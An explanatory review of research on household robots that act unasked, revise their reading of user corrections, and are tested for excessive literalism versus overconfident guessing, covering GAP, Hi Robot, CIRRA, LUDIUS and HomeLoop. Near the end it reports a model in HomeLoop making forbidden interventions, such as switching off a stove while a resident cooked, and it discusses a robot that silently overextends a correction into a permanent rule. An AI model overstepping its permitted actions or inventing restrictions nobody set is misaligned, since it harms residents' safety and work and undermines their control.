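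A figure of −159.9% means that the resident made about 260 moves with STREAK in the house for every 100 she would have made alone. Based on the F1 scores, for every 100 such moves, the plain language model spared her about a dozen but made her put something back nearly 190 times. STREAK would have done even worse without Patel and Chernova's limit of two moves per time step. It disrupted few of her planned moves, probably because she had already put most things back by the time she needed them.

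Even the oracle saves fewer than half of her moves, because she often makes several within one time step and the robot can't make them first. GAP saves about 40% as many moves as the oracle.

The last column shows how much the results depend on the simulated person. The plain language model scores as mildly helpful with the scripted resident but very counterproductive with the responding one. The scripted resident never puts anything back, so her score can't show when a robot creates more work than it saves.

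### How GAP decides what to move

GAP (grounding, anticipation and planning) observes for five days without acting, then retrains every five days on all its observations so far.

1. **Goal vocabulary.** A language model reads each day's list of object moves, divides it into episodes and names them. It reuses old names where it can and revises them when needed. For example, "cereal for breakfast" becomes "cereal or oatmeal breakfast" after it sees a morning with oatmeal. Nobody has to list the household's goals in advance.
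2. **Task graphs.** For each goal, the program draws a graph whose points are moves, such as "milk to table", and whose links carry the probability that one move follows another. It also stores how long after the start of the goal each move usually comes.
3. **Particle filter.** This is a way of tracking many guesses at once. GAP keeps 1,000 guesses about which goals the resident is pursuing, up to three at a time. When she moves something, guesses that explain the move gain weight. If she undoes one of the robot's placements, guesses that had counted that step as done lose weight.
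4. **Next goal.** A small neural network predicts which goal she will start next and when, so the robot can prepare for it.
5. **Planner.** The program proposes moves and scores each one by its probability, whether earlier steps are still missing, whether the time is right, and how often she has accepted that object in that place.

GAP avoids repeating a placement that the user has just undone. Its acceptance estimate decays by a factor of 0.9 a day, so a rejection counts about half as much after a week, and the robot will eventually try again.

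GAP also learns from her reactions how early to act. It starts by acting up to 30 minutes ahead. Each success lengthens this lead time by about 1.7 minutes and each rejection shortens it by about 3.3, so it settles where she reverses one placement in three. That rate may be tolerable for cereal bowls but would be unacceptable for anything the robot throws away. The cost rule for a single sheet of paper shows why a robot would need a different limit for each kind of action.

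It was more reliable at helping with the current goal than at preparing for later ones. With the responding resident, 62% of its moves for a current goal were useful, compared with 53% of those for a future goal. Moves for future goals made up about a quarter of the total.

The robot's own moves also enter the records it learns from. GAP saved the scripted resident 36.1% of her moves when it only watched until the last five days, compared with 30.8% when it acted throughout. When Patel and Chernova removed the moves she rejected before retraining, net savings fell by 14.3 percentage points. They suspect that the trimmed records no longer resembled the home the robot was working in. A robot should therefore probably keep its own moves in its records and label them.

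### What the simulated resident leaves out

GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, plays the resident, so the size of the negative figures depends on how it interprets its prompt. One sentence of the prompt lets the resident undo a move if she has no foreseeable use for the object, but the final instruction lets her do so only if leaving the object there would do harm. A model that gives more weight to the looser condition will undo far more moves. GPT-4o mini is also the "plain language model", so the −174.5% is weak evidence of how well much stronger models would do in 2026.

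The test also gives every move equal weight. The scores imply that GAP spared the resident roughly 26 to 30 moves in every 100 and made her put something back 8 to 12 times. If putting something back bothers her about three times as much as an ordinary move, GAP's advantage disappears, even before counting the moves it disrupted.

The simulated user's goals come from the recordings and never change, so the test measures labour saved but not the robot's influence on what she chooses to do. Patel and Chernova also chose the confidence threshold at which GAP acts because it gave the best scores, which may slightly inflate its results. They say researchers should check the simulated results in studies with real users. *PACT* (2026), which tests robots that ask before acting when nobody has given a command, also relies on simulated people.

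### When people welcome it

*Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026) reports the study most favourable to unrequested help, in which 18 adults built a tower of coloured bricks from memory. One brick in each layer lay across the table, so they had to stand up to get it. Each person worked under three conditions: alone, with a small robot that helped only on request, and with one that fetched the distant brick and pointed out mistakes unasked. An operator at a nearby desk controlled the robot, though participants believed it was acting on its own.

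Twelve participants preferred the robot that took the initiative, one preferred working alone, and five, who wanted more control, preferred the robot that waited to be asked. Participants worked more slowly with either robot than alone but found the task less tiring. In *Initiative in Robot Assistance*, an earlier experiment of the same size, people worked best with a robot that helped whenever it could but preferred to decide when the robot helped. Arreghini and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their harder task.

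The robot in the tower study knew the goal, and everyone needed the fourth brick. This is level L1, so the result shows that people like unrequested help when it is nearly always right. It does not show whether they would like GAP, which had one in three of its placements reversed.

A robot that speaks up unasked may do less well. In *When May I Help You?*, Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026) put 28 pairs of people in an escape room with a child-sized humanoid. With half of the pairs, the robot spoke only to answer someone who used its name or to pass on scheduled hints. With the others, it responded to everything anyone said and offered help after 90 seconds of silence. The talkative version averaged 98 exchanges against the quiet version's 29, but its ratings were not significantly different. Thirteen of 14 pairs escaped with the quiet robot and 10 of 14 with the talkative one. Vitry and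 colleagues report this as a trend (p = 0.077), but that figure matches a test that counts all 56 people separately, although partners succeed or fail together. Counting pairs gives p = 0.33, so the gap could easily be chance.

Timing seems to matter as much as accuracy. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), 14 of 20 people doing an assembly task preferred asking a human helper to having one step in. With a robot helper, as many liked the idea of active assistance as liked asking. But six said help that comes too promptly can be annoying, and one said an expert would not want it very soon. In the 60 trials of *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026), even a strong model, GPT-6 Astra, mistimed its warnings by an average of 4.1 seconds and its guidance by 12.6 seconds.

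Whether people want a robot to act unasked also depends on the chore. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people, all under 35, to rank four kinds of household robot. The fully autonomous robot, which could start tasks without a command, was among the favourites for watering plants and fetching the mail, but came last for preparing a snack for a child with allergies and for fetching medication.

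### Whether to ask first

The largest study here found no benefit from having an AI assistant offer help before acting. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, gave 571 American workers a written scenario about preparing a presentation, in which the assistant either responded to their request, offered help and waited for an answer, or sent a finished draft unasked. Participants rated how much the help threatened their sense of competence. The average was 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the unrequested draft. The last two did not differ significantly. In an earlier experiment with 761 people, unrequested help was also more threatening than requested help, whether it came from an AI or a colleague.

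These were imagined office tasks that people's careers depend on. Few people's pride is at stake when they carry plates, but an offer to take over the cooking in front of guests might hurt in the same way.

A robot that moves heavy things has another reason to ask. *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026) studied robotic furniture for people growing old at home. Participants often wanted the furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer, to avoid surprise and injury. They welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full or during routines such as taking medication. Otherwise they preferred to request help themselves. The two studies don't contradict each other, because confirmation can prevent a collision even if it doesn't protect a person's pride.

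Asking well in advance may work better than asking at the moment of acting. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025), people preferred a robot that asks permission to share personal information before an event in 199 of 200 answers, and in about half of those they wanted it to ask again during the event. Yang and colleagues report similar results for chores, estimating people's sense of control at 2.5 out of 5 when a robot acts on its own after its owner has taught it, and 1.5 when the manufacturer programmed it. A resident could show the robot once how she likes breakfast laid out and tell it to do so on weekdays, so that she wouldn't have to ask each day and the robot wouldn't have to guess.

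The laboratory sessions were short, and the surveys asked people to imagine a robot they had never lived with. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review, calls for longer studies in real settings. Such studies could show whether a resident who is glad at first to find her bowl on the table misses getting it out herself a few weeks later.

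## Revising the interpretation after a correction

A household robot will sometimes misread what people want. They may correct it by speaking, taking an object back, or undoing its work later. A correction is strong evidence that the robot made a mistake, but weak evidence of what the mistake was. For example, Ana might say "Not that one" when the robot, clearing her table, lifts a letter from a stack to put it in a tray.

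### Four meanings of one remark

Ana may want the robot to leave only that letter alone, leave all the papers alone, wait until she has finished sorting them, or let her handle papers because they are private.

| What she may mean | Other papers tonight | This letter tomorrow | Other papers tomorrow | Things other than papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not this letter | Clear | Leave | Clear | No change |
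| Not any papers | Leave | Leave | Leave | No change |
| Not now | Leave | Clear | Clear | Perhaps leave whatever she is busy with |
| Not you | Leave | Leave | Leave | Perhaps leave her medicine and laundry too |

The robot should immediately stop and put the letter back where it was, because that is right whichever she means. It can also follow the narrowest interpretation and leave this letter alone from then on. The other three interpretations are guesses until it has more evidence.

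Her wording is some evidence of what she meant. If she had meant all the papers, she would more often have said "leave the papers", as the speaker in the RSA model picks the phrase that best conveys her meaning. The table uses invented figures. Its last column covers the case where the robot lifts a different letter the next day and she objects again. The probability that she objects is 0.9 if she meant "not any papers" or "not you", and 0.05 otherwise.

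| | Before she speaks | Chance of saying "not that one" | After the remark | After the second objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not this letter | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Not any papers | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Not now | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Not you | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

After the first remark, there is still a 0.25 chance that she wants the other papers left alone tonight. The robot can reasonably leave them for one evening, since that would inconvenience her little. A permanent ban based on the same 0.25 chance would be overconfident. If she had only said "Stop!", which fits all four meanings equally well, the chance would have been 0.60.

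Even after a second objection, the robot can't tell whether she objects to anyone moving her papers or only to the robot doing it. If it sees her partner Ben tidy papers away without complaint from her, the second explanation becomes more likely. The robot could also ask, "Just this letter, or all the papers?" Right after a correction is a good time to ask, because she is already paying attention to the robot.

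### Remarks in the middle of a task

To use a spoken correction, the robot has to process it while moving. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Physical Intelligence that does this with two models. A VLM reads the camera pictures and the conversation and writes a short command such as "pick up the cup", and a VLA turns the command into movement. The VLM writes a new command every second, or immediately when someone speaks. In one test, the robot was clearing a table and had picked up a bowl when the user said "that's not trash", and it put the bowl back down.

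Few recordings of robots include people interrupting them, so Shi and colleagues generated the interruptions. They cut recordings of remotely operated robots into skills lasting one to three seconds. For each skill, a large VLM wrote a request or remark that could have led to it. The system trained without these invented remarks ignored corrections such as "this is not trash".

The researchers tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command fitted the request and the scene. Hi Robot's accuracy was on average over 40% higher than when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose the commands. When a human expert wrote them instead, the vision-language-action model (VLA) carried them out almost flawlessly, so most failures came from choosing the wrong command.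 The scores combine opening requests with later remarks, so they don't measure how often the robot handled a correction properly.

After saying "leave it alone", the user tells Hi Robot when it may resume the earlier task. This works for a correction that means "not now", because the robot doesn't have to guess how long the correction lasts. The trials cover single tasks, so they don't test whether the robot would treat the bowl as rubbish again the next day.

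Later work has focused on how an interruption affects the rest of the plan. According to *ExpressMM* (2026), systems that allow interruptions generally monitor the task, the user and the surroundings, then stop or change the affected action and update the plan. In *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make these updates. Four of the researchers typed instructions to a virtual robot in a simulated home. The robot paused after each action so that they could interrupt, and they corrected its plan when it misunderstood. They collected 484 utterances.

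A model had to turn each utterance into the exact sequence of actions and name the right objects. Its prompt included ten similar examples from the rest of the collection. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| When the person spoke | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| After the robot had successfully finished a plan | 74% | 71% |
| Mid-plan, after an action that worked | 50% | 50% |
| Mid-plan, after an action that failed | 42% | 30% |

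In one case the robot was carrying an egg to the counter when the user typed "actually take it to the pot". The language model's new plan began with picking up the egg, which the robot was already holding.

For the mid-plan cases, the models could write "continue" instead of listing the remaining steps, and an ordinary program filled them in. Without this shortcut, accuracy after a successful action fell to 24% for GPT-5 mini and 21% for Qwen. Each of the two mid-plan rows covers fewer than 40 utterances, so differences of a few points mean little, but this drop is large. The researchers chose these small models because a robot has to interpret every remark quickly and cheaply.

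Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *CIRRA*, also limit how much of the plan a language model may change. Their program handles new instructions that arrive during a task, and responds in one of four ways:

- It *fuses* the new job with the current one when both involve the same place.
- It *queues* the job for later.
- It *clarifies* by asking a question when the action or the place is missing, instead of guessing.
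- It *preempts* the current task in an emergency or when the person says to do something first.

To combine two jobs, CIRRA keeps every existing step in its original order. It finds the part of the plan that takes place in the right location and lists the positions where the new step could go. A language model then rejects positions that would cause conflicts and picks the best one left. Each skill also has a label for whether the robot may stop it immediately, only at the next safe point, or not at all. A robot holding a letter can stop at once, but one pouring coffee must first tip the pot upright.

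Using the language model Qwen3-8B, CIRRA chose the right response in 74.2% of 120 written household episodes. The same model scored 59.2% when asked to pick one of the four responses directly, and the best method that rewrote the whole plan scored 44.2%. Always queueing would have scored 39.2%. With the larger Qwen3-32B, CIRRA's lead over asking the model directly shrank to about four points (91.6% against 87.5%). The benchmark also favours CIRRA because its correct answers follow the same rules that CIRRA uses.

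In 125 trials with a humanoid robot at two tables, excluding those in which it failed to grasp an object, CIRRA always interrupted the current skill at the right moment. Competing methods averaged at most 51.6%, but they did not use the labels.

CIRRA's rule for fusing suits additions, such as "Bring the salt too," better than corrections such as "not that one," which remove a step. A robot that only inserted steps could put Ana's letter back on the stack, then resume its plan and pick the letter up again. To handle corrections, the program also has to delete the step the person objected to and keep the rest.

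### When the person takes over the movement

Ana may also take hold of the arm or steer the robot herself. Her movement improves on what the robot was doing, but she may care about only one of its many features. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each takeover with a remark, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate".

Their program treats the seconds before the takeover as an example of the mistake and the person's own movements as an example of the remedy. A VLM proposes an explanation in the form of a cost:

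cost = gate × (correction + λ × task)

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. For the mug, it might be 1 only while the robot is setting the mug down. The correction term grows as the mug tilts, the task term keeps the robot working towards its goal, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The program then checks the explanation against the recordings. Before the takeover, the gated correction term must exceed a trigger threshold at least once, and its average must be higher than during the takeover. If either check fails, the VLM revises the explanation. The next time the robot works, the VLA proposes several movements, and if the term exceeds the threshold, the program chooses the movement with the lowest predicted cost.

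With three to six corrections for each of three real tasks, the robot completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, it succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections. A VLA retrained directly on people's corrections succeeded 28% of the time, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it had the same number of corrections or three times as many.

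The hardest part is deciding when a correction should apply again. Bahety and colleagues taught the program to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle from one correction, then tested it in ten new scenes. They steered the robot towards the handle in all ten, and the program prevented every collision, but the test couldn't show whether it also interferes when it shouldn't. The program sets the threshold at the lowest value it saw before any takeover, so for a given cost function, further corrections can only make the rule trigger more readily. A person also labels which corrections belong together, but a robot told "not that one" doesn't know this.

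### Using words to pick out what matters

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language to work out which features of a demonstration matter. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a score for how well a movement suits the person, from examples. In the paper's test, a robot arm carries a coffee mug across a table, near a laptop and a person. Someone guides the arm around the laptop and says, "Stay away." Taken alone, the path could mean that she wants the mug far from the laptop, close to the person, or moving in a curve, and the instruction alone doesn't specify what to stay away from.

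A language model compares her path with the shortest one and rewrites the instruction, in this case as "Stay away from the laptop". It then marks which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene are relevant. During training, the program changes each irrelevant number at random and adds a penalty if the predicted reward changes. This teaches the reward network to ignore details such as the person's position.

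Hwang and colleagues measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two movements. A method that used the words but not the marks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. In a test with six simple preferences, the language model clarified ambiguous instructions correctly 76.4% of the time. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers it marked as relevant were irrelevant. Using the marks as a penalty handled these errors better than deleting the unmarked numbers.

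These were demonstrations, but a physical correction is a short demonstration too. If Ana takes the letter out of the gripper, puts it on the sideboard and says "I haven't paid that", the robot can tell from her words that the unpaid bill matters, rather than another feature such as the colour of the envelope. This helps only if the robot's description of a letter includes whether it is a bill. Otherwise, as with Milli and colleagues' missing features, the robot would attribute her objection to something it does record.

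### Separating purposes from steps

A correction can also contain too much detail. Ana might say, "Take it to the sideboard, open the top drawer and put it in." She may care about the drawer, or only that the letter is safe. *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) tested a way to find out which before the robot starts. The person describes a task in ordinary words, then lists the steps. The program removes steps that later ones imply, such as walking to an object before grabbing it, and the person can restore any of them. The person then marks where only the outcome matters and which steps can happen in any order.

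Sixty-one people tried the program online with a simulated hospital robot. Half had to achieve two set outcomes and half chose their own task. The program cut the average list from 9.5 steps to 4.5 in the first group and from 5.9 to 3.1 in the second. When the researchers moved the objects, the robot's plans from the shortened lists were 22% shorter than those from the original lists in the first group and 10% shorter in the second, because the robot no longer went to the objects' old locations.

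However, 40% of those who chose their own task restored at least one step the program had removed. One participant wanted the medicine to go directly to the doctor to avoid liability. A robot that generalises from Ana's correction by dropping "unnecessary" details would make similar mistakes, so it should check with her before deciding that the drawer doesn't matter. Li and Porfirio had a known intention to compare the result with only for the set task, so a shorter list in the other group isn't necessarily more accurate.

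### Corrections nobody mentions

Ana may say nothing and move the papers from the tray back to the table after the robot has left. She may dislike the tray, or she may have needed the papers for an hour. Suppose the robot starts with a 30% chance that she dislikes the tray. If she does, she moves the papers back 90% of the time, and if she doesn't, 20% of the time. When the robot finds the papers on the table once, it raises its estimate to 66%, and when it finds them there again on another day, it raises the estimate to 90%.

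The robot learns this only if it checks its earlier placements, and it may not know who moved the papers. GAP lets the effect of an undone placement fade, which is a sensible default when nobody has explained the correction. But a spoken "never put my letters there" should hold until Ana withdraws it.

### Repeating the mistake or overlearning it

If the robot lifts the same letter the next day, it may have stored nothing, failed to recognise the letter, or taken Ana's correction to mean "not now". Ana will notice and correct it again, which gives the robot more evidence.

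Turning one remark into a permanent rule is harder to detect. If the robot concludes that it must never touch papers, it stops moving them, and Ana has nothing to object to. The pile grows, and she may think the robot is bad at clearing tables, not realizing that it is obeying something she said in March. The robot won't discover the error by itself either, because it never tests the rule by moving papers. It can avoid this by mentioning the rule when it applies: "I've left the papers because you stopped me on Tuesday. Should I keep doing that?"

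### What a stored preference should record

To revise its interpretation after a correction, the robot needs a record of the original remark as well as the conclusion it drew. Stoyanchev and colleagues' program saved each corrected misunderstanding with the state of the scene, the person's words and the right sequence of actions, but a household record needs more than this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
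| Who | Ana |
| When | Tuesday, 6:40 p.m. |
| Evidence | Spoken: "Not that one" |
| About what | A letter from the stack on the dining table, on its way to the tray |
| What the robot did | Put it back |
| In force | Leave this letter alone |
| Unconfirmed | Leave all papers, wait until she has finished, or leave papers to her |
| Review | Ask if she objects again |
| Who can change or delete it | Ana |

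Storing Ana's words lets the robot reinterpret them later. If it stored only "Ana: no papers", it couldn't tell that she had never said that. Recording her name matters when Ben asks for the table to be cleared, and recording the date helps when her habits change. A separate field showing whether an entry is in force keeps a guess from becoming a rule when the software copies it from one file to another.

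When someone deletes a preference, the software has to remove its effects as well as its entry in a list. If the robot concluded from Ana's remark that her letters are private, and then that her parcels are too, the software needs to link each conclusion to the remark so that it can withdraw or recheck them. Otherwise the robot might still leave her parcels in the hall after she deletes the rule about letters. The software must also remove the remark from any log used for later training, or the robot could learn the rule again.

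How easy it is to remove a correction depends on how the robot learns. OopsieRecover leaves the VLA unchanged and keeps each correction as a separate cost, so deleting the cost removes the correction. Retraining the VLA on Ana's corrections would instead spread their effects through the network's weights. To remove her remark, the builder would have to retrain an earlier version without it.

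## Testing for excessive literalism and for overconfident guessing

Builders learn of a mistake through a correction only after someone has had to put up with it, so testers want to find mistakes before the robot enters a home. They also need to know whether the robot is too literal or guesses too much, because making it less literal usually makes it guess more.

### What one success rate leaves out

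The LUDIUS paper by Kim and colleagues opens with a resident who is tying their shoes by the door and says, "It's raining." If the resident told the robot on earlier mornings, "I cycle to work. When it rains, bring me my rain jacket," the robot should fetch the jacket. If the resident had instead said that they drive and don't need rain gear, there may be nothing to fetch, even though the remark and the hallway are the same.

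Suppose a tester writes 100 such pairs, so the robot should fetch something in half of the 200 episodes and nothing in the rest. A robot that always takes remarks literally will never fetch anything, and one that always infers a request will fetch something every time.

| Robot | Right when help was wanted | Right when nothing was wanted | Success rate | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
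| Always literal | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always infers | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Decides by coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Uses the history, with some slips | 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The first three robots have the same success rate but would be very different to live with. The last column assumes that slips in the two halves of a pair are unrelated.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of episodes. If 80% of them call for an inference, a robot that always infers scores 80% despite failing every episode that calls for a literal reading. Three of HandMeThat's four levels require inference beyond the words of the instruction, so that benchmark gives a robot few chances to infer too much. Build What I Mean comes closer to a paired test because its pragmatic and literal speakers leave out the same details.

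### Writing the pairs

To write a pair of test cases, the tester keeps the instruction and the room the same and changes one fact that reverses the right action, such as something the resident said last week, who is speaking, or whether a carton is empty.

The tester should also include changes that ought not to affect the robot's behavior. *IntentionNav* (2026), a benchmark in which a robot must find an object from an indirect request, expresses each need in formal, natural, casual and emotional wording. If the robot finds the object after the formal request but not after the emotional one, it is reacting to the tone. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) calls such changes "nuisance" perturbations and calls those that require a new action "counterfactual".

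Derner tested when a robot should act, ask or refuse, using tasks for a factory cell and a delivery robot. He wrote four versions of each task instead of a pair, with one clear, one ambiguous, one infeasible and one unsafe instruction. Because the task stays the same, a difference in score between clear and unsafe instructions can't come from one set having harder tasks.

The four versions of a task resemble each other, so they aren't four independent results. Derner therefore treated his 181 instructions in the new settings as 50 groups when he calculated uncertainty. Likewise, 100 pairs count as 100 independent results, not 200.

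Someone other than the test's writer should check the intended answers. Derner chose an action for 608 instructions before looking at the intended answer. His choice matched it for 197 of the 200 factory and delivery instructions, but for only 70 of 80 kitchen instructions from an existing dataset. People can evidently disagree about whether a robot should ask a question before carrying out an ordinary kitchen request, so a tester should either remove the disputed pairs or not expect any robot to score 100%.

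### Scoring the errors separately

The tester can then report two error rates:

- The *literalism rate* is the share of episodes calling for an inference in which the robot did only what the words asked.
- The *guessing rate* is the share of episodes not supporting an inference in which the robot acted on one anyway.

Tests should separately count how often a robot asks questions, because a robot that asks about everything avoids both excessive literalism and overconfident guessing. Derner's program asked about 29% of the household test instructions, compared with 23% for a plain prompt.

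The tester also has to separate a wrong decision from a failed grasp. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that pick up objects in simulation. Each scene contains several objects that the robot could plausibly pick up, and only the instruction determines which one is correct. A robot that reaches for the wrong object has misunderstood the instruction, while one that reaches the right object but can't lift it has a control failure.

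Zhao and colleagues give a robot half a point for reaching the right object and half for lifting it. A robot that always reaches the right object but never lifts it averages 0.5, the same as one that lifts the right object half the time and goes to the wrong one otherwise. These problems need different fixes, so they also report the two stages separately. In their tests, the vision-language-action model GR00T N1.7 often reached the right object but rarely lifted it.

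Next, the tester weights the errors by the harm they do, using the earlier figures of 100 for throwing away a needed paper and 1 for leaving waste on the table. Suppose two robots each make 20 mistakes in 200 episodes, so both have a success rate of 90%. One leaves waste behind 20 times, for a harm score of 20. The other leaves waste 18 times and throws away two needed papers, for a score of 218. If the tester has kept the individual outcomes, another household can apply its own weights without repeating the test.

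Detecting rare, irreversible errors takes many trials. Derner's program made no errors on 142 unsafe instructions, but that result is still consistent with a true error rate of up to 2.1% at 95% confidence.

### Checking stated confidence

To check a robot's confidence, the tester groups episodes by the confidence the robot stated, then compares that confidence with how often the robot was right in each group. Suppose it stated 0.95 in 120 episodes and was right in 85% of them, and stated 0.60 in another 80 and was right in 65%. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05. Their average, weighted by the number of episodes, is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, which is called the *expected calibration error*.

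A robot can have a low calibration error without being useful. The always-literal robot could state a confidence of 0.5 in every paired episode, be right half the time, and have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score distinguishes this robot from a more accurate one. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The always-literal robot scores 0.25, and a robot that states 0.9 and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09.

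Confidence that hardly varies is also of little use. When Derner collected ten answers to each calibration instruction, all ten agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the model. Confidence based on these votes therefore put most instructions in the same group, whether they were easy or hard.

### How LUDIUS works

LUDIUS, published in November 2026, is the broadest test of these abilities for household robots. Its five authors all work at LUDO Robotics, which has a commercial interest in the subject. The test has 750 scored episodes and 210 unscored ones that supply background, divided among six simulated weeks. Three of the weeks follow an older married couple, an engaged couple and two roommates. The other three focus on situations with several people, safety, and the customs of a family celebrating Korean New Year.

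The robot under test is a VLM with a set of commands such as "search", "pick up", "hand over" and "say". It receives a panoramic picture, the residents' speech and the household rules, and can look up facts from earlier days. A second language model plays the residents. It usually picks one of the reactions written for the episode, but invented a new one in 10% of cases.

When the right behaviour leaves a physical result, an ordinary program checks for it. In one episode, Margaret asks for "my usual bowl". She had called the blue bowl her usual one on an earlier day, while her husband had called the green one his, so the robot passes if she is holding the blue bowl at the end. Programs alone decide 272 of the 450 episodes in the three household weeks. A third language model judges most of the rest, which depend on what the robot said. In a sample of 50 judgments, it agreed with the majority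 of three people on 46, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

Some episodes test for excessive literalism. The robot should respond to "It's arctic here" by turning on the heating, and should understand that a resident who says lunch is still keeping them full is declining food. Other episodes test for overconfident guessing. The robot fails if it treats a single observation as a habit, or if it joins two residents' conversation when they pause for three seconds.

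When an instruction is ambiguous, the robot may either ask or make one low-risk attempt that it can undo. For example, if told "Take care of the dining table", it could ask whether to clear only the dishes, move the documents too, or wipe the table. It must ask before throwing something away or touching anything private. A robot that asked about every instruction and then followed the answers could pass all of these episodes, so the score needs a companion test with clear instructions.

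### What the models scored

The table shows the percentage of episodes each model passed. Kimi K3 is the highest-scoring model with open weights.

| Model | All 750 episodes | Several people (100) | Safety (100) | Family customs (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5 | 77 | 78 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0 | 71 | 79 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3 | 71 | 86 | 82 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.1 | 63 | 77 | 87 |
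| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0 | 65 | 70 | 77 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9 | 62 | 83 | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | 69.3 | 56 | 72 | 72 |

Every model in the table did worst with several people present. Kim and colleagues also took the best model from each of six developers and averaged their scores for each skill. Averages were near 88% for interpreting indirect remarks, handling ambiguous instructions and changing course after a correction, but 66% for theory of mind, which here means keeping track of what each person knows and believes. Individual models scored between 27% and 87% on theory of mind. In one example, a resident asks for an apple that someone threw away while she was out. A robot that searches the kitchen for it is following her words, but she needs to hear that the apple is gone.

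Many gaps in the table are too small to rank the models. On 100 episodes, the standard error of the difference between 77% and 71% is

√(0.77 × 0.23/100 + 0.71 × 0.29/100) ≈ 0.062,

or about 6 points, as large as the difference itself. It would take roughly 400 episodes for a gap of that size to reach the usual threshold of two standard errors. The models faced the same episodes, so a tester who knows which ones only one of them passed can be somewhat more precise. If Astra alone passed 14 and Fable alone passed 8, the standard error would be 4.7 points, and the gap would still be inconclusive. Over all 750 episodes, Astra's lead over Fable is also within one standard error, but its lead of 7.5 points over GPT-5.6 Sol is more than three.

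### Decisions, commands and the software around the model

LUDIUS reports the robot's decisions and execution separately. A judge model reads each episode and decides whether the robot was attempting an appropriate response, and a program calculates the share of the robot's commands that succeeded. In one episode, Margaret has told the robot in confidence that an old friend plans to stay. Her husband Arthur asks it to get the guest towel ready if a friend is coming and to put the towel away if not. Getting the towel ready would reveal the visit, and putting it away would deny it.

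GPT-6 Astra suggested that Arthur ask Margaret, and left the towel alone. GPT-4o moved the towel to the living room, carrying out the literal request without trouble but making the wrong decision. A small Gemma model wrote a discreet refusal but never issued the "say" command, so Arthur heard nothing. Under a plain success rate, the last two count as the same failure.

Much of a model's score can come from the software around it. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the three household weeks, adding one component at a time. It passed 46.2% of episodes with a minimal interface, 67.0% with better-organised tools, 77.4% with memory search, and 79.5% with a fuller prompt and labelled faces. The better-organised tools produced the largest gain because, before they were added, the model often wrote its reply as text instead of speaking it aloud. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence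 that a model misunderstands people.

The same pattern appears in their own fine-tuned model. Training raised a small open model from 26.8% to 52.9% overall, mostly through better execution. On the safety episodes, its pass rate rose from 30% to 47%, but the share of those episodes in which it aimed at the right response fell from 60% to 55%. The training data included episodes from the same simulator, though with different homes and residents, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

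LUDIUS comes closest to a paired test in an experiment with reversed customs. Kim and colleagues rewrote 11 episodes so that, for example, children received food before their elders instead of after them. Of the 77 combinations of seven models and 11 episodes, 57 had passed under the original rules, and 56 of those also passed under the reversed ones. The other run failed because Gemini used up its budget searching its memory. The models were therefore following the stated rule, not their own idea of the custom. Counting the untested combinations as failures, they got both versions right 73% of the time.

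### What a simulated week leaves out

Because each episode has only one appropriate outcome, LUDIUS leaves out the disputes between sensible people that *RobotValues* collects.

The residents may also react differently from real people. Each episode starts with a history in which the robot behaved correctly, so the test is closed-loop only within an episode, and the robot never faces a resident who has stopped trusting it. The simulator does not simulate motor control, identifies the speaker for the robot, and stops the clock while the model computes its response.

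A test that runs for six simulated weeks can still miss overconfident guesses if it covers few homes. *HomeLoop* (2026), a benchmark for robots that work with smart-home devices, tested a Gemma model on 174 combinations of home and task in ten homes beyond its main test house. The model passed 42.0%, compared with 60.3% for the same tasks in the main house. It also made forbidden interventions in 15 episodes, compared with none in the main run. In seven of the eight homes that included the stove task, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

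### Robots that ignore the words

These tests assume that the instruction influences what the robot does. When a command such as "pick up the blue bowl" succeeds in LUDIUS, the simulator moves the blue bowl. On a physical robot, however, a VLA may carry out the command, and several studies have found VLAs whose actions depend little on the wording.

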